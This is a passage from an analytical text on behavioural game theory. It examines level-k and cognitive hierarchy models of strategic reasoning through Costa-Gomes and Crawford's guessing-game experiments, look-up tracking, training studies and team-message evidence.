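Following the model would have raised earnings by only 7 to 9 percent in four data sets, but by 40 percent in the mixed-equilibrium games. If a player who thinks many steps earns only 8 percent more than an average player, stopping early may be sensible.

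### What an average of 1.5 says about individuals

Groups with different mixes of players can have the same average of 1.5 steps. For example, half the players could be at step 0 and half at step 3, with nobody at steps 1 or 2. A Poisson distribution with τ = 1.5 puts 59 percent of players at steps 1 and 2, but this figure is calculated from the formula, because Camerer and colleagues did not classify individual subjects and count them.

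Chong and colleagues came closer to counting the people at each step by estimating the shares without the Poisson formula. They used the same five data sets and added seven signalling games, in which one player has private information and sends a signal to the other. The first three columns of figures below show these estimates, and the last shows what the Poisson version implies.

| Data set | Step 0 | Steps 1 and 2 | Step 3 or more | Steps 1 and 2 under Poisson |
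|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl and Wilson | 25% | 24% | 48% | 58% |
| Cooper and Van Huyck | 42% | 55% | 4% | 51% |
| Costa-Gomes and co-workers | 21% | 48% | 32% | 58% |
| Mixed equilibria | 20% | 61% | 17% | 59% |
| Market entry | 50% | 48% | 1% | 48% |
| Signalling | 79% | 18% | 3% | 20% |

Chong and colleagues call the free and Poisson shares "reasonably close", which is true for four of the data sets. Dropping the Poisson formula also improves the fit very little, except for Stahl and Wilson's data, where the free estimates put exactly 12 percent at every step from 1 to 6. Chong and colleagues had required the shares to keep falling once they had started to fall, and the equal shares look like an estimate held at the limit of that requirement. The 48 percent at step 3 or more is therefore probably not a reliable count either.

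Still, players at steps 1 and 2 are a majority in only two of the six data sets. They are a quarter to a half of all players in three of the others, and less than a fifth in the signalling games. The claim is better supported if it covers only people who think strategically at all, because without step 0, players at steps 1 and 2 are a majority everywhere except in Stahl and Wilson's games. How well the claim holds therefore depends on whether step-0 players really exist.

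There are good reasons to doubt that everyone the CH model places at step 0 does no strategic thinking. Crawford and colleagues point out that step 0 also serves as the model's error term, so anyone who slips, misreads the payoffs or follows a rule that the model lacks is counted there. Level-k models usually allow every type to make errors, which helps explain why they can fit the data with so few real L0 players. Chong, Camerer and Ho partly concede the point when they write that step-0 players may be "unlucky" and not "dumb", since somebody who analyses a game carefully and makes one mistake can look random. If many of the people at step 0 were really attempting one or two steps, the average number of steps in the population is higher than τ.

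Chong, Ho and Camerer (2016) revised their treatment of step 0 in *A generalized cognitive hierarchy model of games*. Instead of choosing at random, level-0 players now favour options that never yield the minimum payoff, whatever the opponent chooses. The researchers also added a parameter, α, for what they call stereotype bias. A player now raises the true share of each lower level to the power α before forming a belief. With α = 1, this is the original CH model. With α = 2 and τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 31 percent of the others to be at level 0 and 69 percent at level 1, instead of 40 and 60 percent. As α grows without limit, the player's belief approaches one in which everybody is at whichever lower level is most common, which is close to the level-k model. Chong and colleagues report that the new model fits better than both the CH and level-k models in 55 games from four data sets,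 and in three new games.

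## Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006): sixteen guessing games for each subject

Costa-Gomes and Crawford set out to identify how each individual reasons, whereas the Poisson formula gives only the share of players at each step. They had 88 students play sixteen two-person guessing games each, with numbers chosen so that L1, L2, D1 and equilibrium players would usually make different guesses. A student who gives the L2 answer once may have reached it by luck or by other reasoning, but one who gives exactly that answer in game after game is very probably reasoning as an L2 player does. About half of the students were this easy to classify.

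### The games

Each player has a target and two limits on his guess. The lower limit is 100 or 300, the upper limit is 500 or 900, and the target is 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5. Both players can see all six numbers, and they guess at the same time. A player earns more the closer his guess is to his own target times his partner's guess. For example, if his target is 0.7 and his partner guesses 600, his ideal guess is 420. Players may enter numbers outside their limits, but the computer moves such a guess to the nearest limit before scoring it.

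If e is the distance between a player's guess and his target times his partner's guess, his score in points is

max(0, 200 − e) + max(0, 100 − e/10)

A perfect guess earns 300 points. Each unit of error subtracts 1.1 points up to a distance of 200 and 0.1 points after that, so even a player who expects to be far off gains by getting closer. None of the sixteen games has a guess that is best whatever the partner does. They differ in this from the two-person version of Nagel's game, where a guess of zero can never lose and a player has no need to predict his partner.

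The sixteen games are eight games that each subject played from both sides. One game is the same from both sides, so subjects played it twice, as their third and twelfth games. They had a new partner for every game and saw no results until the end, when each drew five games at random and received 4 cents for every point scored in them. They earned about $33 on average, plus a show-up fee.

Seventy-one of the subjects had to click on boxes on the screen to see the limits and targets, which let the experimenters record what each person looked at. The other 17 could see all the numbers throughout. The two groups' guesses did not differ significantly, so Costa-Gomes and Crawford pooled them.

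Costa-Gomes and Crawford recruited their subjects at the University of California, San Diego, mainly from quantitative courses, and turned away almost everyone who had studied game theory. They also gave a test on the rules and sent home those who failed. These dismissals, together with a few voluntary departures, reduced the larger group by 20 percent and the smaller one by 11 percent. The subjects were therefore not a cross-section of the public, and the conclusion that most of them understood the games is partly a result of the screening.

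Before the real games, subjects also played four unpaid practice rounds, with different limits and targets, and then saw how often people in their session had made each guess. This feedback varied between sessions, but the variation seems to have had almost no effect on later play. Subjects could also have learned just by thinking about one game after another, but guesses in the repeated game were not significantly different the second time, and only two of the 88 subjects seem to have switched from L1 to L2 partway through.

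### Two games worked through

In game 13, the player has limits of 300 and 500 and a target of 0.7. His partner has limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 1.5.

- An L1 player thinks that his partner picks at random between 100 and 900, which averages 500. He guesses 0.7 × 500 = 350.
- An L2 player thinks that his partner is an L1. Such a partner expects the midpoint of 300 and 500, which is 400, and guesses 1.5 × 400 = 600. The L2 player guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420.
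- An L3 player thinks that his partner is an L2, who expects 350 and guesses 1.5 × 350 = 525. The L3 player guesses 0.7 × 525 = 367.5.
- An equilibrium player guesses 500.

To see why the equilibrium is 500, suppose the player guesses some number x. His partner's best response is 1.5x, and the player's best response to that is 0.7 × 1.5x, or 1.05x. Each exchange raises his guess by 5 percent until he reaches his upper limit of 500. The partner's best response is then 750. The player's best response to that would be 525, but he cannot go above 500, so neither can improve.

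Repeatedly deleting dominated guesses also leads to 500, but it takes 22 rounds. The player cannot guess below 300, so his partner should never guess below 450, and the player should therefore never guess below 315. Every two further rounds raise the player's minimum by another 5 percent. Across the sixteen games, the number of rounds a player needs ranges from 2 to 52.

In game 13, an L3 guesses more than an L1 but less than an L2, so a guess closer to the equilibrium is not a sign of more steps of reasoning.

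In game 11, the player's target is again 0.7 and his partner's limits are again 100 and 900, but the partner's target is now 1.3 and the player's own limits are 300 and 900. An L1 player uses only his own target and his partner's limits, so he still guesses 350. But the product of the targets is now below one (0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91), so each round of best responses lowers the player's guess by 9 percent, and the equilibrium drops to his lower limit of 300.

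| | L1 | L2 | L3 | D1 | D2 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 13 | 350 | 420 | 367.5 | 420 | 420 | 500 |
| Game 11 | 350 | 546 | 318.5 | 451.5 | 423.2 | 300 |

Costa-Gomes and Crawford call the product of the targets the only important difference between these games, which is true for the equilibrium. But the L2 guess also changes a lot, mainly because the player's upper limit is now 900, so an L1 partner expects him to guess 600 and so guesses 780.

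The games also differ in whether they can separate L2 from D1. In game 13, a D1 player rules out guesses by his partner below 450 or above 750 (1.5 times his own limits), expects 600 and guesses 420, the same as an L2 player. In game 11, he can rule out only guesses below 390, so he expects 645, the midpoint of 390 and 900, and guesses 451.5, almost 100 below the L2 guess.

L2 and D1 guesses differ in thirteen of the sixteen games, while in Nagel's two-thirds game they are always the same. The guesses of any two types in the analysis differ in at least eight games, and in nearly twelve on average. Each game allows between 200 and 800 whole-number guesses, so people are unlikely to match a type's guess by accident.

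### The subjects whose type is plain

Of the 88 subjects, 43 matched one type's guess to within half a unit in at least seven of the sixteen games. Twenty matched L1, 12 matched L2, 3 matched L3, 8 matched equilibrium, and none matched D1 or D2.

Luck cannot explain these matches. A person who picks whole numbers at random between his limits has less than one chance in a trillion of hitting a given type's guess in at least seven of the sixteen games. People prefer round numbers, and several of L1's guesses are round (350, 500, 600), so accidental matches are more likely than that. But even if one guess in ten matched by accident, only about one subject in 2,000 would reach seven.

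Seven games is less than half of the sixteen, and some of these subjects followed their type much more closely than others. One matched L1 in all sixteen games, and two matched L2 in all sixteen. Thirteen subjects, eight L1 and five L2, matched their type in twelve or more games. The 20 L1 subjects made the exact L1 guess 68 percent of the time, and the 12 L2 subjects made the exact L2 guess 72 percent. The rates were lower for L3 subjects (48 percent) and equilibrium subjects (54 percent).

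Another reason to be careful about the eight equilibrium subjects is that they did well when both targets were below one or both were above, but much worse when one was below and the other above, even though the standard ways of finding an equilibrium are no harder to apply in those games. In the nine games where the L3 and equilibrium guesses differ, 44 of these subjects' 72 guesses missed the equilibrium, all in the direction of the L3 guess. Costa-Gomes and Crawford suspect that many of these subjects, and the apparent L3s too, used some blend of the two rules. Subjects they had trained to find the equilibrium hardly ever showed this pattern.

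### Assigning a type to everyone else

To classify the other 45 subjects, Costa-Gomes and Crawford had to assume how subjects make mistakes. In their "spike-logit" model, a subject has the same type in all sixteen games. In each game he makes that type's exact guess with probability 1 − ε, which is the spike. Otherwise he makes another guess within his limits, and the probability of each wrong guess depends on how much money he would expect to earn from it if his type's beliefs were true. A second parameter, λ, measures how strong this dependence is. All wrong guesses are equally likely when λ is zero, and they cluster near the best guess when λ is large.

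For each subject, Costa-Gomes and Crawford found the type, ε and λ that made his sixteen guesses most probable. The estimate of ε is the share of games in which he missed his type's guess. An exact match counts for far more than a near miss in this model, so in game 13 a guess of 420 is strong evidence for L2 and a guess of 415 is weak evidence. The types included L1, L2, L3, D1, D2 and equilibrium, plus a "Sophisticated" type who best-responds to what the subjects actually did. Someone who could predict other people accurately, by whatever means, should fit Sophisticated best.

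This procedure classifies 43 of the 88 subjects as L1, 20 as L2, 3 as L3, 5 as D1, 14 as equilibrium and 3 as Sophisticated. It assigns every subject a type, no matter how bad the fit. On the log-likelihood scale, a subject who matches his type in all sixteen games scores 0, and random guessing scores about −99. One of the L1 subjects, who made one exact L1 guess and eight dominated guesses, scored −97.3. For ten subjects, the best-fitting type was not significantly better than a model of random guessing. Excluding them leaves 37 L1s and 20 L2s.

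Allowing wrong guesses to depend on expected earnings, through λ, improved the fit significantly for only about a third of the subjects, so most people's mistakes were not small slips around the right number. Costa-Gomes and Crawford take this as a sign of errors in reasoning rather than a lack of effort. For example, two subjects sometimes seem to have forgotten to multiply by their own target.

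### Testing the types against other people's guesses

The list of types might leave out a rule that many people use, and the procedure would then assign those people to the closest listed type. A listed type might also fit somebody by luck. To check for both problems, Costa-Gomes and Crawford used an idea from the econometrician Jerry Hausman. They treated each subject's sixteen guesses as a type, which they called a pseudotype. Then they compared how well each subject's estimated type explained his guesses with how well the other 87 subjects' pseudotypes did.

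If Costa-Gomes and Crawford had left L2 off their list of types, the real L2 players would have been assigned to other types. But their guesses would have been nearly identical, so each player's guesses would have predicted the others' better than any listed type could. Such a group is called a cluster. The test found five clusters, with 11 people in all, and none revealed a common rule missing from the list.

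Costa-Gomes and Crawford describe these people in the 2004 working-paper version. Two shifted from L1 to L2 during the experiment, and two others may just have been careless L1s. Two seemed to mix L3 with equilibrium, and two more played equilibrium only when the targets were both below or both above one. The last three made up their own rules, which they explained in a questionnaire. One of them multiplied his partner's limits by his own target, moved each result inside his own limits if necessary, and took the average. In game 13 this rule gives 400, where L1 gives 350. The rule makes no sense as a way to maximise earnings, but it explains 13 of his 16 guesses.

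The check for lucky fits compares each subject's estimated type with the other 87 subjects' pseudotypes. If a subject's guesses were unrelated to the seven types and to everyone else's guesses, each pseudotype would have about a one-in-eight chance of fitting them better than all seven types, so about 11 of the 87 would do so. Costa-Gomes and Crawford rejected the estimate if 12 or more did, which removed 15 people. With the 11 people in clusters and four others whose guesses looked random, 30 of the 88 subjects were left unclassified.

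The working paper describes this as a weak test that catches only the most obvious fits that occur by chance. The test also cannot detect a rule that only one person uses.

### Three-quarters of whom?

The number of L1 and L2 players depends heavily on which of these procedures one accepts.

| | Type apparent from 7 or more exact matches | Best-fitting type | Without random guessers | After the pseudotype test |
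|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 20 | 43 | 37 | 27 |
| L2 | 12 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| L3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| D2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 14 | 13 | 11 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 45 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| L1 and L2, share of classified subjects | 74% | 72% | 73% | 76% |
| L1 and L2, share of all subjects | 36% | 72% | 65% | 50% |

At every stage, about three-quarters of classified subjects are L1 or L2. Their share of all participants ranges from 36 to 72 percent, and the most defensible estimate is half. Adding the record of what people looked up barely changes that estimate, to 43 of 88. "Most people reason one or two steps" therefore fairly describes the people whom the types describe well, but not the whole sample.

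Even among the 44 people in the last column, the evidence for each person's type varies in strength. Twenty-eight of them matched their type exactly in at least seven games. The classifications of the other 16 depend on the error model, and a few are very doubtful. For example, one person classified as L2 made only two exact L2 guesses and made four dominated guesses.

Little is known about the unclassified subjects. Costa-Gomes and Crawford think it will be difficult to find a model that describes them better than random choice does. They conclude that deviations from equilibrium come almost entirely from level-k thinking "to the extent that" anyone can predict them, a condition that excludes many deviations. In a later survey, Crawford and colleagues say they do not claim that level-k models describe all or most deviations from equilibrium.

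Costa-Gomes and Crawford suggest that having to look up the numbers one at a time may also have pushed subjects towards a fixed calculation. Of the 23 subjects who matched a type in ten or more games, only two came from the group that could see all the numbers, although that group was 19 percent of the sample. But this is a small sample, and almost the same share of each group matched a type in at least seven games (8 of the 17 who could see all the numbers and 35 of the 71 who had to look them up).

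### Dominance and equilibrium play

Subjects avoided dominated guesses 90 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for random guessing. Only 14 subjects made dominated guesses in more than a fifth of the games, so even most of the unclassified subjects were not guessing at random.

Of the subjects' guesses, 75 percent survived two rounds of deletion and 53 percent survived three, compared with 41 and 34 percent of random guesses. These figures are weak evidence of how far anyone reasoned. In game 13, 94 percent of guesses survived four rounds, but four rounds only rule out numbers below about 331, so 85 percent of random guesses would have survived too.

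Eighteen percent of all guesses were exact equilibrium guesses. That share is far higher than random guessing would produce, but it overstates how many people reasoned their way to equilibrium. The highest rate was 69 percent, in game 5, where every type from L1 upwards guesses 500. Leaving that game out lowers the average to 14 percent. In the eight games with one target below 1 and the other above 1, the rate was about 7 percent.

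Equilibrium reasoning would not have paid well either. According to the working paper, a subject who made the equilibrium guess in every game could have expected to earn $35.98 from playing the other subjects, only slightly more than the $34.63 for L1 guesses. L2 guesses would have earned $38.73, and the best possible responses to what people actually did would have earned $40.53, so an L2 player's crude picture of other people cost less than $2.

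### The missing dominance reasoners

Nagel's data did not show whether people who guess 22 in the two-thirds game are L2 or D1 players. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data are strong evidence against D1. The two types guess differently in 13 of the 16 games, and twelve people were clearly L2s while nobody was clearly a D1.

The error model assigned five subjects to D1 and none to D2, but their guesses do not support D1. None of the five made more than three exact D1 guesses. Two were following rules of their own, D1 described another two no better than random choice did, and the one who passed the pseudotype test made two exact D1 guesses in sixteen games.

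Weak incentives can't explain why L1 players are so visible and D1 players are absent. A D1 player had little reason to be precise, since if his beliefs were correct, switching to the guesses of the next most profitable type would have cost him only $0.85 over the whole session. But the corresponding loss for L1 was $1.22, which is not much more, and 20 people still made exact L1 guesses again and again.

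This evidence concerns a particular way of using dominance, so a person who deleted dominated guesses and then chose among the rest differently would not match D1 or D2. But if several people had done this in the same way, the pseudotype test should have found them as a cluster. The difficulty of the reasoning is probably part of the explanation, since people whom Costa-Gomes and Crawford trained to use D1 made more mistakes than people trained to use L2.

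Subjects can obey dominance without thinking about it. An Lk player's guess survives k rounds of deletion in these games because it results from k successive best responses. An experimenter who sees only that a guess survived two rounds cannot infer that the subject carried out two rounds of deletion.

### What an exact match rules out

People may depart from equilibrium for reasons unrelated to depth of reasoning, such as misunderstanding the game, caring about their partner's earnings, or disliking risk. In earlier experiments, any of these might have made a subject look like an L1.

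Costa-Gomes and Crawford used a scoring rule under which risk aversion would not change the guesses of L1, L2, L3 or equilibrium players. An L1 player in game 13 thinks his partner's guess is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 900, so his ideal number is equally likely to be anywhere from 70 to 630. Guessing 50 too high lowers his score as much as guessing 50 too low, so his best guess is the midpoint, 350, however much he dislikes risk. L2, L3 and equilibrium players each expect their partner to guess one particular number, so they see no risk.

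Repeated exact matches are strong evidence against confusion and concern for others. The L1, L2 and L3 guesses each maximise a player's own earnings if he understands the rules and holds a particular belief about his partner. A player who misread the rules, or gave up money to help or harm his partner, would normally guess different numbers. He might guess 420 in game 13 by coincidence, but he would be very unlikely to guess 546 in game 11 as well, and then match the L2 guess in five or ten more games. For the 35 subjects who matched L1, L2 or L3 in at least seven games, the most likely explanation of their departures from equilibrium is a mistaken belief about other people.

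The argument does not extend to the 45 subjects without a clear match. If the error model assigns one of them to L1, then L1 fits better than six alternatives, but the person could still be confused, altruistic, spiteful or following some unlisted rule. Costa-Gomes and Crawford say that these estimates are as ambiguous as those in earlier studies.

Even for the 35, the match shows only which formula fits, and different reasoning can lead to the same formula. The L1 guess, for example, is the player's own target times the midpoint of his partner's limits. A player might calculate this because he believes his partner chooses at random, or because it is an obvious thing to do with the numbers on the screen. The formula does at least use the partner's limits, whereas someone who treated the game as a private puzzle would use only his own limits and target. The working paper reports no sign of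 such people.

### Which version of L2?

In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's definition, an L2 player believes his partner is an L1 who makes no mistakes. Other researchers define level 2 differently, and the sixteen games can test some of these definitions.

The data give little support to either Stahl and Wilson's L2 type or their Worldly type. Their L2 player expects an L1 partner to make errors, and in these games both types would guess between Costa-Gomes and Crawford's L1 and L2 guesses. Only four of the 88 subjects guessed in that range in eight or more of the sixteen games, and random guesses would fall there in about four games. The subject who guessed there most often, in ten games, described a rule of their own that was nothing like Worldly.

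The games cannot separate the level-k L2 from a step-2 player in the CH model, who expects a mixture of random players and L1s. In the two-thirds game, these two guess 22.2 and 26.7 respectively, because the target depends on an average. In the sixteen guessing games, the step-2 player's best guess depends on which type of partner is more likely. With τ at 1.5, the step-2 player in game 13 believes there is a 60 percent chance that his partner is an L1, who guesses 600. The ideal answer to that guess is 420. If he moves one unit away from 420, he loses 1.1 points with 60 percent probability and gains at most 1.1 points otherwise. He therefore guesses 420, as an L2 does, and the two make the same guess in all sixteen games as long as τ is above 1.

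At τ = 1.5, a step-3 player in the CH model also makes the L2 guess, so some of the 17 people whom Costa-Gomes and Crawford count as L2 could be step-3 players. The Poisson formula at that value puts 33 percent of players at step 1 and 38 percent at steps 2 and 3 together. After the pseudotype test, 31 percent of subjects count as L1 and 19 percent as L2. The formula is therefore about right for L1 but predicts twice as many people making L2 guesses as the test could confirm.

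## Whether subjects reason the way their choices suggest

A subject who makes the exact L2 guess in game after game has almost certainly found the L2 formula, but his guesses don't show how he found it or why he stopped there. To learn more about the reasoning, experimenters have recorded which numbers people look at before choosing, asked them to explain their choices to a team-mate, and taught some of them to reason further to see whether they can.

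### From clicks to calculations

Costa-Gomes and Crawford required 71 subjects to look up the limits and targets. Each of the six numbers was in its own box, and subjects had to close one box before opening another. They could open any box as often as they liked but could not take notes. The software, MouseLab, recorded every click.

Crawford (2006), in *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, explains the two assumptions that connect clicks to reasoning. The first is that a person who uses a number must have opened its box. The second is that people open boxes one right after the other when the first step of a calculation combines their numbers, because clicking again is easier than remembering. The second assumption is less secure, because someone could open all six boxes, memorise the numbers and work everything out afterwards. The order of the clicks would then not show how they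 had reasoned, though Crawford notes that brain imaging might still detect something.

Under these assumptions, each type has to make certain look-ups.

| Type | Boxes the player must open | Boxes to open one right after the other |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Partner's two limits, own target | Partner's two limits |
| L2 | All six | Own two limits |
| L3 | All six | Partner's two limits |
| D1 | All six | Partner's target and own lower limit; partner's target and own upper limit |
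| Equilibrium | Both targets, one of partner's limits | The two targets |

In game 13, the player has limits of 300 and 500 and a target of 0.7, and his partner has limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 1.5. An L2 player needs his own limits and his partner's target to predict that his partner will guess 600, his partner's limits to check that 600 is allowed, and then his own target to choose his guess. An equilibrium player can multiply the two targets, see that the product is above one, and enter 0.7 times his partner's upper limit, or 630. The computer lowers this to 500, the correct guess.

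Equilibrium therefore requires opening only three boxes, the same number as L1, so too much searching is not why subjects missed it. L2 and D1 both require all six boxes and differ only in the order. In game 13 they reach the same guess of 420 by nearly the same arithmetic. The L2 player averages 300 and 500 and then multiplies by 1.5, while the D1 player multiplies each number by 1.5 and then averages, so an L2 player who happened to multiply first would look like a D1 player.

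### What the subjects looked up

Some subjects' clicks follow the L2 calculation almost perfectly. Subject 108, who made 13 exact L2 guesses, began each of his first three games by opening his own lower and then upper limit, his partner's target, his partner's two limits and finally his own target. Ten of the 12 people whose guesses plainly fitted L2 completed the L2 look-ups within their first or last nine clicks in at least ten of the sixteen games. Nobody had taught them to search this way, and their searches closely resembled those of subjects whom the experimenters had trained to make L2 guesses but had not taught how to search.

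Subject 309 shows why it is worth checking subjects' look-ups as well as their guesses. He made the exact L2 guess in all sixteen games, but in the first five he never opened his partner's lower limit, and in the first game he didn't open the upper limit either. Crawford concludes that in those games the subject could not have been making L2 guesses for the reason the theory assumes, and that his guesses were correct only by luck. This seems a little harsh, because in the first game he opened both of his own limits and both players' targets, which is everything the L2 calculation needs except the check that his partner's guess is allowed. He was probably reasoning as an L2 player and overlooking that check. After the fifth game he made the missing look-ups almost every time.

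The method can also wrongly reject the type that a subject followed. Subject 415 made nine exact L1 guesses, but he usually opened his own target between his partner's two limits instead of after them. This broke the rule about consecutive look-ups, so the analysis reclassified him as a D1 and then rejected that classification too. Costa-Gomes and Crawford believe that he was an L1 who could comfortably hold three numbers in his head.

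Using guesses and look-ups together, Costa-Gomes and Crawford classify 29 subjects as L1, 14 as L2, 10 as equilibrium, one as L3 and one as Sophisticated, and leave 33 unclassified. Twelve of these 55 classifications rest on guesses alone, because the 17 subjects who could see all the numbers had nothing to look up. Without look-ups, the counts were 27 L1, 17 L2, 11 equilibrium and 30 unclassified. Two people moved from L2 to L1, two gained a type and five lost theirs. (The paper's text says that four lost theirs, but its subject-by-subject tables show five, and the totals require five.)

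The two sets of counts were bound to be similar, because guesses count for nearly six times as much as look-ups in the combined estimate. Their similarity is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears. The tables also list the type that best fits each subject's look-ups alone. Of the 35 subjects who had to open boxes and whose guesses clearly fitted one type, only 16 had look-ups that best fitted the same type.

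Part of the disagreement comes from the statistical method, which favors a type that fits a subject's searches consistently, even if it doesn't fit them well. Subject 214, for example, made 11 exact L2 guesses and searched efficiently for an L2 in 14 of the 16 games, but the method labels his searches L1 because they fitted L1 moderately well in 15 games. Look-ups are therefore better for checking a type that someone's guesses suggest than for identifying a type on their own. Subject 312, one of the two people who gained a type, searched like an L2 in 15 games but made the exact L2 guess only once, so his classification depends almost entirely on how far one trusts his look-ups.

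### Matrix games, where look-ups matter more

Look-ups are more useful when several ways of thinking lead to the same choice. This often happened in an earlier experiment that Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta ran with students at the University of Arizona and reported in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (2000; final version in *Econometrica*, 2001). Subjects played 18 matrix games without feedback, with 8 to 16 payoffs per game hidden in boxes. In one of these games, the subject picks a row, his partner picks a column, and each cell lists the subject's payoff first.

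| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 75, 51 | 42, 27 |
| B | 48, 80 | 89, 68 |

An L1 player needs only his own four payoffs. T averages 58.5 and B averages 68.5, so he chooses B. An L2 player first looks at his partner's payoffs, finds that L averages 65.5 and R averages 47.5, and expects L. He then compares his own payoffs if his partner plays L, which are 75 from T and 48 from B, and chooses T.

Someone who goes for the largest number on his side of the screen also chooses B, because of the 89. Costa-Gomes and colleagues call this type Optimistic, and it makes the same choice as L1 in all 18 games. But an L1 player has to compare his payoffs systematically along rows or columns, while an Optimistic player can scan them in any order. L2 and D1 also match each other's choices in most of the games but search differently.

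When Costa-Gomes and colleagues classified subjects by their choices alone, the most common types were L2, D1, and L1 or Optimistic, which could not be told apart. When they added the look-ups, L1 and L2 each accounted for nearly half of the subjects, and the increase came mostly from D1 and Optimistic. They put the combined share of L1 and L2 at 65 to 90 percent and that of D1 at 0 to 20 percent, depending on how much one trusts their model of search. These shares are not comparable with the 50 percent in the guessing games, because the matrix-game analysis assigns every subject to one of nine types, leaving nobody unclassified.

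Some evidence supports the model of search. In a separate session, Costa-Gomes and colleagues taught students to find equilibria and paid them for doing so, without telling them how to search. In 94 percent of the cases where these students chose the equilibrium option, their clicks included all the consecutive look-ups that equilibrium reasoning requires. The rate was 47 percent when they chose something else. The look-ups therefore accompany successful reasoning, but they are also common when someone fails to reach the equilibrium.

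### Subjects who knew the computer's rule

If people stop at L1 or L2 because they cannot reason further, they should also struggle when told exactly what their opponent will do. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had 148 other students, in San Diego and York, play the sixteen guessing games against a computer. They told each student which rule the computer followed, taught the student to work out its guesses, and paid students according to their results against it. Students in the L2 group, for example, learned that the computer made L1 guesses, so their best response was the L2 guess. Each student also had to pass a test on the guesses of their assigned type. *Studying Cognition via Information Search in Two-Person Guessing Game Experiments* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2007) reports the results.

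| Type whose guesses were correct | Students who passed the test | Failure rate on the test | Exact guesses by those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 25 | 0% | 80% |
| L2 | 27 | 0% | 91% |
| L3 | 18 | 0% | 85% |
| D1 | 30 | 3% | 62% |
| D2 | 19 | 5% | 57% |
| Equilibrium | 29 | 19% | 70% |

Most students could produce the guesses of any type. The equilibrium group made exact equilibrium guesses 70 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the untrained subjects who played each other. Seven of the 36 students in this group failed the test and went home, which raised the rate somewhat. Even if those seven had never made an equilibrium guess, the rate for the whole group would have been 57 percent. Individuals tended to do either very well or very badly, which the averages don't show.

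L1 is the simplest rule, but students in the L1 group matched it less often than students in the L2 and L3 groups matched theirs. The L1 group's computer chose at random, and Costa-Gomes and Crawford suspect that some students in that group thought they could outguess it.

Seven subjects in the D1 group passed a test in which L2 answers were wrong, but then made L2 guesses in the real games, which significantly reduced their earnings. One of them made the exact L2 guess in all sixteen games. No other group shifted to a different rule in this way. The shift suggests that L2 reasoning comes more naturally than deleting dominated choices, and helps to explain why D1 players are so hard to find among untrained subjects.

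These results make inability alone a poor explanation for the rarity of equilibrium play. Most subjects like these can do the arithmetic, so many of the untrained ones probably guessed as they did because of what they expected from their partners. But the trained students both knew what their opponent would do and had learned a method for working out the answer. An untrained subject might have been able to follow the equilibrium argument but never have thought of it, and Costa-Gomes and Crawford mention lack of training as a possible reason for failure to play the equilibrium.

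Results from the eight untrained subjects who seemed to play equilibrium suggest that training does matter. They guessed the exact equilibrium 22 percent of the time in games with one target below one and the other above, compared with 86 percent in the other, easier games. The trained equilibrium students did about equally well in both kinds of game. Crawford concludes that the untrained eight followed some rule that merely imitates equilibrium in the easier games. Their questionnaires did not reveal the rule.

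### Bargaining, with information and training given separately

An older set of experiments gave the two kinds of help one at a time. Colin Camerer, Eric Johnson and co-workers, who introduced the study of look-ups in games, published these experiments in 1993 and 2002, and Crawford summarises the results. Two players took turns making offers on how to divide a sum of money, for up to three rounds. The sum was about $5.00 in the first round, $2.50 in the second and $1.25 in the third, and subjects had to open a box to see each amount.

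If both players care only about money, they can solve the game by starting at the end. The player who makes the first and last offers can keep almost all of the $1.25 in the last round, because his opponent gets nothing by refusing. In the second round, his opponent must therefore offer him about $1.25 of the $2.50 and can keep the rest. So in the first round, he needs to offer only about $1.25 of the $5.00. To work this out, he has to know the second and third amounts.

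Offers were far from this solution. Nineteen percent of subjects never looked at the second amount, and 10 percent never looked at the third. Subjects spent 60 to 75 percent of their looking time on the first amount and only 5 to 10 percent on the third, and they usually moved forwards through the rounds instead of backwards. Those who looked ahead more tended to make or accept offers closer to the solution, but the relationship was weak.

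Camerer, Johnson and co-workers then told subjects that they were playing against a computer that simulated a rational, self-interested player, which removed any doubt about the opponent's reasoning and presumably any wish to be fair. Offers moved towards the solution but were still far from it, and subjects' searches changed little. Their offers came close to the solution and their searches started at the last round only after they had learned to reason backwards from it.

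So in this game, mistaken beliefs about the opponent were only part of the problem, and many people needed to learn the method. The same may not be true of the guessing games. Players in those games move simultaneously, so nobody has to reason backwards through time, and Crawford suggests that looking for an equilibrium may come more naturally. Still, the bargaining results are a good reason not to treat the trained students' success as proof that untrained people could have done the same.

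### Messages to a team-mate

Clicks cannot show what an L1 player thinks the others will do. In Nagel's two-thirds game, a guess of 33 looks like one step of reasoning from a starting point of 50, but two steps from 75 lead to the same number.

Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, got people to state their reasoning by having them play a guessing game in teams of two. Teammates simultaneously sent each other a suggested guess and a written argument for it. After reading the messages, each made a final decision, and one of the two decisions, picked at random, counted for the team. Subjects therefore had a financial reason to explain their thinking clearly, since their partner's decision might count. Each argument was the subject's own because it was written before the subject read the partner's message.

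The starting points that Burchardi and Penczynski inferred from these messages did not differ significantly from 50, the value that level-k models assume, which supports the assumption for the group as a whole. Almost 60 percent of the players at higher levels started from exactly 50, but the standard formula could give the wrong level for many of the other 40 percent or so.

Burchardi and Penczynski also estimate that about a third of participants did not reason strategically at all. This is hard to reconcile with the view that L0 players exist only in other players' minds, and is closer to the cognitive hierarchy model, which puts 22 percent of people at step 0 when τ is 1.5. The comparison is loose because a person whose message ignores the other players may not have picked a number at random, and someone who reasoned well but explained it badly could be counted as nonstrategic.

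### Limits of belief and limits of ability

Even if a subject's guesses, clicks and messages all indicate L2 reasoning, they do not show whether he stopped there because of his ability or because of his beliefs about his partner. Liu's proof implies that an ordinary game will not distinguish between the two explanations.

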